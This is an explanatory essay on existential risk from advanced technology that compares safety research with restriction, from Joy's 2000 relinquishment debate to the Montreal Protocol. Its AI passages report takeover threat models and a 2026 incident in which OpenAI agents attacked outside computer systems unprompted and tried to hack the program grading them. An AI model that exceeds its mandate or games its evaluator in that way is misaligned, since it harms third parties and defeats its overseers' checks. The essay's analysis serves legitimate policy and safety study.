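# Safety research or restriction: two responses to existential risk from advanced technology

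## The dangers in question and three kinds of response

Some technologies could, by accident or misuse, kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to recover. Since about 2000, scientists, philosophers and, more recently, legislators have argued over what to do about them. Some want research to make such technologies safe before they arrive, while others want to ban, delay or limit the technologies themselves. Participants have cited ordinary environmental policy, such as rules on smoke, sewage and refrigerants, both as a model to copy and as an example of what would fall short. Advanced artificial intelligence is now the main case, although it was one of several when the argument began.

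### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines it as a risk that, if it came to pass, would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reaches this definition by classifying risks according to how many people they endanger (one person, a local group, or all of humanity) and how severely. A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential disaster is both global and terminal.

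The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classes a world war with conventional weapons, moderate global warming and even a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years as endurable, though they would be horrible. The distinction matters for policy because people have learned to manage ordinary disasters by living through them. Epidemics, car crashes and Chernobyl all left survivors who could change the rules afterwards. After an existential disaster nobody could do that, so any protection has to work the first time.

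Bostrom's definition counts a permanent loss of potential as an existential disaster even if people survive, so a permanent end to technological progress would itself be one. Someone who accepts the definition can still favour giving up or postponing a particular technology, but cannot treat giving up technology in general as the safe option.

A risk also doesn't have to be physically real to count as existential. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but nobody knew that at first. Bostrom still calls it an existential risk, because people can only make decisions based on what they know at the time. Much of the current debate concerns similar dangers, which nobody has either shown to be likely or ruled out.

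*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, observes that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. Bostrom's wider sense is more useful for comparing responses, since some of the feared outcomes, such as a machine taking over and carrying out faulty goals, might leave people alive.

### The technologies

The modern debate started with *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* magazine article by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried that all three can involve self-replication, so one organism or tiny robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would need little more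 than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

Genetic engineering alters the DNA of living things, and the fear is that it could produce a pathogen that spreads more easily or kills more reliably than natural ones. Bostrom gave the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature.

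Molecular nanotechnology would build things atom by atom. A mature form might produce robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves using dirt or living matter and consume the biosphere, an outcome nicknamed "gray goo". Nobody has built such a machine. Bostrom worried more about deliberate release than about a laboratory accident, since careful engineering can make accidents very unlikely.

Joy used "robotics" to mean machines as intelligent as people and able to make improved copies of themselves. He thought such machines possible by 2030, and they could endanger humans without being hostile. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford what they needed to live.

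Most of the worry about robots has since shifted to artificial intelligence, because people fear the intelligence, whether or not it has a body. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In an example from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

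AI now dominates the debate partly because it already exists. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, already negotiate contracts and make sales calls, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and AI has helped scientists design new viruses. So the older dangers partly involve AI too. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how an out-of-control AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens. He adds that these fears do not concern current systems, and that human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

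The other reason is speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. His second worry was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (700 of them, by the L.A. Times' count) attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic harm. Amodei, whose own company builds this technology, forecasts that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

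Nobody can say with any rigour how large the danger is. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10% within a decade but calls the risk from present models low. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Loss of control is a broader category than extinction, so his remark cannot be compared directly with the percentages.

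Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he also says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, told AFP that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific", and some sceptics suspect that frightening warnings help AI companies attract investors. These are fair objections to the figures, but they weaken the case for taking the risk seriously less. Bostrom thinks that case would hold even at about 1%, because so much is at stake.

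### Safety research

Safety research is research meant to make a dangerous technology safe to build or use, or to defend against it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg divides the products of this research into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. It is also a cautionary example, because the military resented the locks, and according to Sandberg the codes may have been all zeros for years. Safety features added late in a project often work badly. In biotechnology, researchers are trying to give modified organisms a genetic code incompatible with other life, so that their genes cannot pass into wild species.

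Defensive technologies leave the danger as it is and reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens would be an example. Another is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which the US National Security Agency, Google and others are hurrying to install before such computers can break today's codes. The boundary of this category is not sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, though one could just as well call them changes to the car.

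A substitute, such as solar power for coal, supplies the same benefit by less dangerous means. It reduces the danger only if people then stop using the original, which may require a lower price or a law.

For AI the central task is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Bostrom's solar-system calculator is a failure of alignment because it pursues the stated goal and ignores everything else the person wanted. Another approach is confinement, which works well enough for an industrial robot behind a fence. Sandberg points out that many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as driverless cars and open-ended question answering, don't allow for it, and he thinks it is far more feasible to control a clever system's motives than to confine an unruly one. Defensive work can also help. For instance, better screening of DNA orders would make it harder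 for people or AI systems to obtain the ingredients of a new virus.

### Restriction

Restriction covers any rule or agreement that bans, delays, caps or licenses the development or use of a technology. The strictest form is a permanent ban. Joy's proposal, which he called relinquishment, extended to the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Most bans are narrower, and some cover only use. For example, a 1995 protocol forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people, but work on lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment has continued.

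A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Congress has not passed, combines a moratorium with a ban. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, it would ban superintelligence outright and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

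Caps limit the scale or speed of development without stopping it, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This approach, called pacing, slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Caps on computing power are conceivable because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres. In that respect, AI does not fit Joy's description of a danger that requires only knowledge.

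Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy a regulator before building or selling each product, as drug companies must with a new medicine. A short delay is a milder restriction, and a company may impose one on itself. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls.

Using one word for restrictions that last two weeks and restrictions that last for ever invites confusion. Evidence that some people would evade a permanent worldwide ban is little help in judging whether a handful of companies could hold back for six months. If those companies did hold back, that would not show that a permanent ban could last.

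### Conventional environmental policy

Environmental policy was an obvious place to look for tools, since it already dealt with harm that crosses borders and that its authors would rather not pay for. Its main instruments are these:

- An emission standard sets the most that a factory, vehicle or product may release, with penalties for exceeding it.
- A pollution tax charges for each tonne released, so a firm saves money by cutting emissions wherever the cut costs less than the tax.
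- In a permit market the government fixes total emissions, issues permits that add up to that total and lets firms trade them, which moves the cuts to wherever they are cheapest.
- An impact assessment obliges a developer to study a project's likely damage before the authorities decide whether to allow it.
- Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives firms a reason to take care beforehand.
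- A treaty commits states to common limits, so that one country's restraint does not simply move the pollution elsewhere.

Several of these are also restrictions, since a standard sets a cap and a treaty can contain a ban. The conventional approach differs in how it treats error. Regulators usually accept some pollution, measure the results and tighten the rules if the damage is worse than expected. Bostrom recognized early that this approach has a limit. He wrote that a rule with imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach involving self-replicating nanobots could end humanity.

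This affects liability most, because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay damages or receive them. It affects impact assessment and the precautionary principle less, because both apply before the event. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. The time to respond may also be shorter for AI than for earlier threats. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has said that climate change left decades and that AI may not, according to IBTimes.

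### Doing both

Research and restriction can be combined. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) recommend much the same for synthetic biology and AI. They cite climate policy as an encouraging precedent, because the deliberate advancement of low-emission technologies has shown that timing can be managed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are matters for research, and the third is a form of restriction.

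The two responses can also combine as research into how to restrict a technology. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked for US support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, though news reports described the statement as a call for a slowdown.

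People disagree about whether research or restriction should come first, which is feasible, and what either achieves without the other. On timing, Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He came to favor slowing down once there was something worth studying. A supporter of earlier restriction can reply that research results don't arrive on a schedule, and that waiting for informative models means waiting for more dangerous ones. On feasibility, Sandberg judges AI too desirable for people to give up and considers safety techniques the most plausible way to avoid the risk. But he is comparing those techniques with bans, and alignment could be unachievable even if bans are unlikely to succeed.

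Each response can also fail if pursued alone. Research may produce a safety method that a hurried developer has no obligation to use, and developers that hold back risk losing ground to competitors. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take the lead. A temporary restriction without research delays the technology but leaves it just as dangerous when the restriction ends.

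## The first debate over giving up dangerous technologies, 2000 to 2002

Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal, and he gave Joy part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy was sure that Kurzweil had understated the dangers, which led him to write his *Wired* essay of April 2000.

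Joy's warning attracted notice partly because he was one of the computer industry's leading engineers. Such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, as Markoff (2000) observed in the *New York Times*. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as technology had existed, usually by insisting that the next generation of it was "really different". That is a reason to distrust alarm in general, but it doesn't show that Joy's particular reasons were wrong. The more useful replies came from people who addressed those reasons and objected to his remedy.

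### Joy's argument

Joy started from the claims that the new technologies could copy themselves and that using them would take knowledge rather than rare materials. He added that governments had made nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, largely in their own laboratories, while companies were now developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale. Most of the products would be welcome, so Joy expected the danger to build up through small advances, each sensible on its own, rather than through a single decision to build something terrible.

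Bill Joy learned from the history of the atomic bomb how hard it is to stop work on a dangerous technology once it has started. The physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, feared that Hitler might get one first. After Germany surrendered, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop. Their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing, and they did. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was close. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but never adopted it, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that the chance to agree on limits comes early and doesn't last.

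Joy then considered two ways of surviving without giving up any technology. One was to leave Earth. He asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, who would be most of humanity, and he thought the danger would probably go with the settlers or follow them later. The scheme he described also relied on space probes that copy themselves, so it would not avoid the risks of self-replication.

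The other was to build defences, or "shields". Joy's first example was the Reagan administration's plan to intercept Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the plan, thought that local defences, at vast expense, might stop all but a few percent of the missiles. He guessed that a complete defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield against nanotechnology, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a system from malfunctioning, as real immune systems do, and attacking the biosphere. He also thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous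 as having none.

That left relinquishment, which Joy called the only realistic alternative he could see. But he reached it by elimination after considering only a few alternatives. He hardly discussed designing the technologies so that they could not get out of control, except to say that some of Drexler's proposed safeguards now struck him as naive. His case against shields was also uneven. He gave a specific reason for fearing a nanotechnological shield, but only asserted that shields against genetically engineered threats would be dangerous too. He never explained, for example, why a new vaccine should be as dangerous as the plague it prevents.

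### How relinquishment was supposed to work

Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" but never listed them. He clearly did not mean all of genetic engineering, because he thought golden rice, a crop modified to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He said his worry was the narrower one that somebody would gain the power to make a plague.

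Joy's model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions. By Joy's account, officials realized that inventing such weapons would take enormous effort, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 extended this restraint to other states. Joy hoped that giving up dangerous technologies could become a habit, and that the nuclear powers might adopt it too. He thought that cutting the world's arsenals to about 100 warheads would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear war.

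The reasoning applies to anything that is hard to invent and easy to copy. But biological weapons were politically easier to give up, because an army could abandon them without depriving anyone of a medicine or a company of its profits. Joy conceded that the civilian and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and that verification becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work.

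Joy expected that giving up dangerous technologies would require an inspection system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to let inspectors see their secrets, presumably in return for new protections for intellectual property, and everyone would lose some privacy and freedom of action. The biological weapons system was a weaker model than Joy implied. The sociologist Hughes (2007) pointed out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the treaty had no means of investigation or enforcement, and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

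Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, had already called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. A code like Joy's could hamper a government or a company, which needs many experts and cannot easily hide a project from all of them. It would do much less to stop a lone extremist with the right training, the kind of person whose new power frightened Joy.

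Joy himself told Markoff, in an interview before the essay appeared, that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

### Kurzweil and the cost of broad bans

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed with Joy about the dangers, and had often defended Joy's scenarios against people who thought them impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields of research. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the methods. He also doubted that a field such as nanotechnology could be closed down, since it was the result of miniaturization in many industries at once, and a country or company that dropped out would be committing "economic suicide". Worst of all, in his view, a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists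 with a monopoly on the expertise.

The question about cancer patients assumes a much wider ban than Joy had proposed. But Joy was vague enough to prompt the question, and even a narrow limit on knowledge could prevent some cures. Gene therapy researchers, for example, use viruses to carry helpful genes through a patient's body, so they, like weapon-makers, want to know what makes a virus spread well.

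Joy's idea also circulated in a narrower form. *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment* (Molloy, 2001) reposts a *New Perspectives Quarterly* interview with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in which the interviewer quotes Joy as wanting to relinquish those technologies "so dangerous that we judge it better if they are never available". This wording would leave most medicine alone, but someone would have to make that judgment before the technology exists, when its benefits and dangers are both guesses. Asked whether the idea was viable, Fukuyama answered that renouncing science had become extremely difficult, beginning with the scientists themselves.

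Kurzweil's point about driving work underground depends on how much a hidden group can discover alone. Joy's reasoning about biological weapons assumed that the original invention takes great effort and that only the copying is easy. If so, ending open research would leave terrorists with nothing to copy. If small groups can make the discoveries themselves, a ban mostly stops the people who would have built the defences. Joy had weakened his own position by saying that the new dangers would not require large facilities.

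Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment. He said he and Joy differed over its "granularity", meaning how broad an area of technology people should give up. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid particular dangerous designs and leave the rest of the field open. Regulators would oversee the work, researchers would develop defences suited to each technology, and the police would use computer-assisted surveillance. He admitted the surveillance would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

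Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, but the defences had improved along with the viruses. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers and networks. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, had already addressed this comparison. He thought the worst a self-copying program could do was disable a machine or a network.

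Kurzweil anticipated that answer and thought it strengthened his case. He argued that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, many people are willing to write them and society's response is fairly relaxed, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a far more intense response. This may well be true, but defences against computer viruses improved because engineers could study many attacks, none of them fatal to the network. A more intense response could not replace that experience if the first successful attack killed everyone.

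### More and the danger of partial bans

Max More, a philosopher, had answered Joy in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. More called relinquishment a fantasy because it required six billion people, many of them poor or ill, to turn down technologies that offered wealth, health and military power. He added that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they were terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero.

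He thought a partial ban would be even worse than none, because only careful and responsible developers would obey it, which would amount to unilateral disarmament. He accepted voluntary limits on inherently dangerous methods where a safer method was available. Otherwise he wanted open societies to speed up their research, so that they would have the most advanced knowledge when a less scrupulous developer caused an accident or launched an attack.

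Joy's precedent was a case of unilateral disarmament, based on the idea that the United States would be safer without a weapon that others could copy. A country can defend itself against a biological weapon without owning one, but it needs vaccines and detectors, and Hughes argued that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and similar agents would hold these back. More's objection is therefore strong against a ban that covers defensive research but weaker against a ban on weapons alone. His own policy is to speed up research, but he gives no reason to expect that this would produce the defences before the weapons. Speeding up all research equally would not change which comes first.

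More also objected on moral grounds. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little and the possible reward is infinite. He said Joy had made the bet look easy by leaving out the suffering and death of billions of people whom the new technologies might have helped. This is a fair complaint, since Joy acknowledged the promised cures but never weighed them against the risk. More added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. This is harder to accept, because extinction would end knowledge and progress too.

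### Whether society would apply the brakes

Joy had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought he had overlooked the ways society restrains technology. In their first reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused both optimists and pessimists of tunnel vision. They argued that such forecasters follow a technology straight from its invention to its ultimate consequences and leave out the courts, customers, protesters and regulators who will change it along the way.

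Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power, and they returned to its history in a longer essay, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted that uranium would soon heat people's houses and power their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Protests, regulation and rival energy producers contributed to the shortfall, along with technical problems. Genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, met consumer boycotts and legal obstacles within a few years. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing one modified maize, StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize was found where it was not permitted.

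Nuclear power and modified crops count against Kurzweil and More as much as against Joy. Social pressure slowed both technologies, although they were commercially attractive. But both were also large, visible industries that needed permits and willing buyers. A boycott has no effect on someone making a pathogen in secret. Opposition to nuclear power also grew after accidents that people survived and could then protest.

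Brown and Duguid argued that nothing copies itself in isolation. An organism needs food, a suitable habitat and an absence of predators, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Artificial replicators would depend even more on their surroundings. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked with them at Xerox, said that such systems function only in carefully controlled artificial environments. The first ones would therefore be fragile, and people could contain them by controlling their surroundings, much as sanitation contains disease. This is a good reason to doubt that a crude early replicator would consume the biosphere by accident, but it is less reassuring about a later one that somebody has deliberately made robust.

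Their judgement of robots now looks mistaken. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old, but AI agents now negotiate contracts. They also noted that experts at a robotics conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, had collectively answered zero. Joy's forecasts were not reliable either. He thought the breakthrough needed for general-purpose molecular assemblers was likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one.

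Brown and Duguid wanted to create new institutions rather than wait for society to sort things out by itself. They compared the task with the American response to industrial upheaval in the early twentieth century, which included antitrust laws and many new associations. They also thought that warnings like Joy's could help prevent the predicted harm. Two hundred years earlier, the economist Thomas Malthus had forecast that population would outgrow the food supply, which had not happened. But people had also used his warning to justify harsh laws against the poor, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new dangers could similarly make people too ready to give up civil liberties. The inspections that Joy proposed would have tested whether people were too ready to do so.

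### A narrow rule for nanotechnology

The debate produced one restriction that both sides could discuss in detail. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Participants drafted rules for the field, the *Foresight Guidelines*, which reached version 3.7 in June 2000. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A factory could still use self-copying machines if they could not survive and multiply outside it.

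The guidelines suggested several ways to achieve this. Designers could make a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, give it a termination date, or encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole design, which would prevent the machines from evolving. Another possibility was Merkle's "broadcast architecture," in which replicators receive their building instructions from a central source instead of carrying them, so an escaped machine cannot multiply. Kurzweil pointed out that this method would not work for living things, which carry their instructions in their DNA.

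The Foresight guidelines were voluntary and were modeled on those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued for genetic engineering about 25 years earlier. Private laboratories had kept submitting their experiments for review under the NIH guidelines even though they did not have to. The Foresight guidelines declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a completely effective ban might avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. They anticipated that later versions might become law, with certified laboratories and random inspections.

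Kurzweil cited the rule against free-living replicators as a good example of fine-grained relinquishment, and More supported similar safeguards. Joy took part in a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested, among other things, requiring developers to carry insurance. The rule was easy to agree on in part because it restricted so little. Nobody could yet build the machines it prohibited, and factories would rarely need machines that could live in the wild. It also protected mainly against accidents. A terrorist would ignore it, and the objection about the 0.01% applies to voluntary rules at least as much as to treaties.

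By 2003 Joy had written two manuscripts for a book to follow the essay, but he told Wired in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) that he was holding back because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. When Huang interviewed him three years later for *How much do we need to know?* (2006), he still wanted to limit access to dangerous information and technologies. His interest in insurance had also grown, and he had come to prefer markets to regulators. In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology*, he proposed to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Companies would pay premiums based on the estimated risk, and the most dangerous products would become so expensive that their makers would withdraw them.

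Joy had noted the main difficulty with this in a footnote to his original essay. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory a company that had to bear the full cost of its risks should never develop nanotechnology. An insurer would face the same problem. A premium covering extinction would be either too high for anyone to pay, which would amount to a ban, or too low to reflect the danger. Insurance makes more sense for accidents that fall short of extinction.

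Hughes judged in 2007 that Joy's essay calling for relinquishment had little effect on policy, though it had encouraged campaigners against nanotechnology and biotechnology, some of whom wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research. Hughes took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but thought that bans on technologies with so many good uses would never pass. He proposed international regulation instead, with agencies that could inspect laboratories and impose sanctions. This would require many of the measures Joy had asked for, and Hughes acknowledged that states and companies had resisted such measures in arms control.

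### Bostrom's alternative: changing the order of arrival

Bostrom, who had discussed these questions with Joy, shared more of Joy's pessimism than Kurzweil or More did. He thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to make than a reliable defence against it, and that there would probably be a "period of vulnerability" when the weapon was possible but the defence was not ready. But he did not think a ban could prevent the weapon from being developed.

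He wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He was writing about a world of many independent states with limited surveillance, and especially about technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Unlike a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, a ban on self-replicating weapons would have to be enforced perfectly. Treaties would not necessarily achieve this, because a few unscrupulous countries could carry on after the rest had stopped, and bargaining over what countries would get for agreeing could defeat a treaty that would benefit everyone. His argument has much less force against restricting a technology that depends on scarce equipment or huge plants, as advanced AI now does.

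Bostrom thought that even where bans fail, people can influence how fast different technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. This was the origin of differential technological development. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could make offensive devices. He thought advances that helped attack and defence equally were neutral for security unless they came from "responsible" countries, for which a lead over potential enemies was an advantage.

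Bostrom's proposal answers Joy's main objection to shields, that they would come too late, by treating their timing as something policy could change. It also fills the gap in More's plan, since it speeds up only some of the research. But someone has to know in advance which research is protective. The Australians who made the lethal mousepox virus were working on pest control, so a funding agency sorting projects into defensive and offensive would have had no reason to delay theirs. Governments would also disagree about which countries were responsible, since most would include their own.

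Bostrom's most surprising recommendation was to get superintelligence early. He knew it could destroy humanity, but he believed people would have to face this danger eventually, whatever they did, so the order in which technologies arrived mattered. A superintelligence could advise on policy and greatly accelerate nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous interval before defences were ready. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed that it might still be better to develop nanotechnology first if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

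The step from "unavoidable" to "early" is weak, because a danger that people must face eventually can still be smaller if they face it later, after more work on how to control it. Bostrom's reasoning about which technology should come first also relied heavily on nanotechnology as the other threat. That part of the case for haste is now much weaker, since nobody has built a self-replicating nanobot and AI has advanced very quickly. Some of the argument still holds, because he expected superintelligence to reduce other risks too.

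He also wanted to promote surveillance, which would make regulation easier to enforce. He recognized that dictators could abuse it and hoped for arrangements that let citizens monitor the agencies watching them. If surveillance improved enough, he would lose one of his reasons for thinking bans unenforceable, which would weaken his objection to Joy.

Bostrom still saw a role for coercion. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, a machine that could make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, defences were years behind, and other laboratories would soon have their own assemblers. In that situation, he wanted an international coalition to limit and closely monitor the use of assemblers until the defences were ready. The coalition would first try to persuade and pressure countries that refused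 to join. If that failed, it should threaten force and, if necessary, use it, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He argued that developing such a technology without adequate regulation was itself an act of aggression, because it endangered everyone else more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would.

He added that the force should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the attacked country, since many of them would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He also wanted the public to consider the moral case beforehand, because democracies find it difficult to act decisively before a danger has been demonstrated, and in this case the demonstration might end humanity.

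This is more consistent with his doubts about bans than it first appears, because the controls would restrict uses of the technology rather than prohibit it, and would have to hold only until the defences were in place. But until then they would have to be almost completely effective, and military force is better suited to stopping a government than to finding a small group with a copy of the plans. Using force against a state with nuclear weapons could also start an all-out nuclear war, which Bostrom also counted among the existential risks.

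## Environmental policy as a model and as a contrast, from the 1987 ozone treaty onwards

People who want international limits on dangerous technologies often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. This part of the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, could destroy ozone. By the mid-1980s a large hole that nobody had forecast was opening over Antarctica every spring. The treaty is probably the most successful international restriction on a useful technology, despite leaks and at least one serious case of cheating.

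### How the ozone treaty worked

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to share research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later, though they were modest at first. In a history of the negotiations, Jehn (2026) credits much of the later success to regular meetings, at which governments revised their aims as the science developed. In 1990, governments agreed to aim for a complete phase-out by 2000, with extra time for developing countries.

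Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this was meant to stop manufacturers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. A fund helped developing countries convert their factories and train staff. Contributions to it had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. Meanwhile, chemical companies developed substitutes, so people could go on buying refrigerators.

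The prospect of restriction gave companies a reason to research substitutes for CFCs, and this research made stricter limits acceptable. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when they seemed likely. The ozone treaty is therefore hard to cite in favour of research alone or restriction alone.

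Governments have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. UNEP puts the reduction at roughly 1.8 million tonnes, weighting each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. If countries keep complying, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

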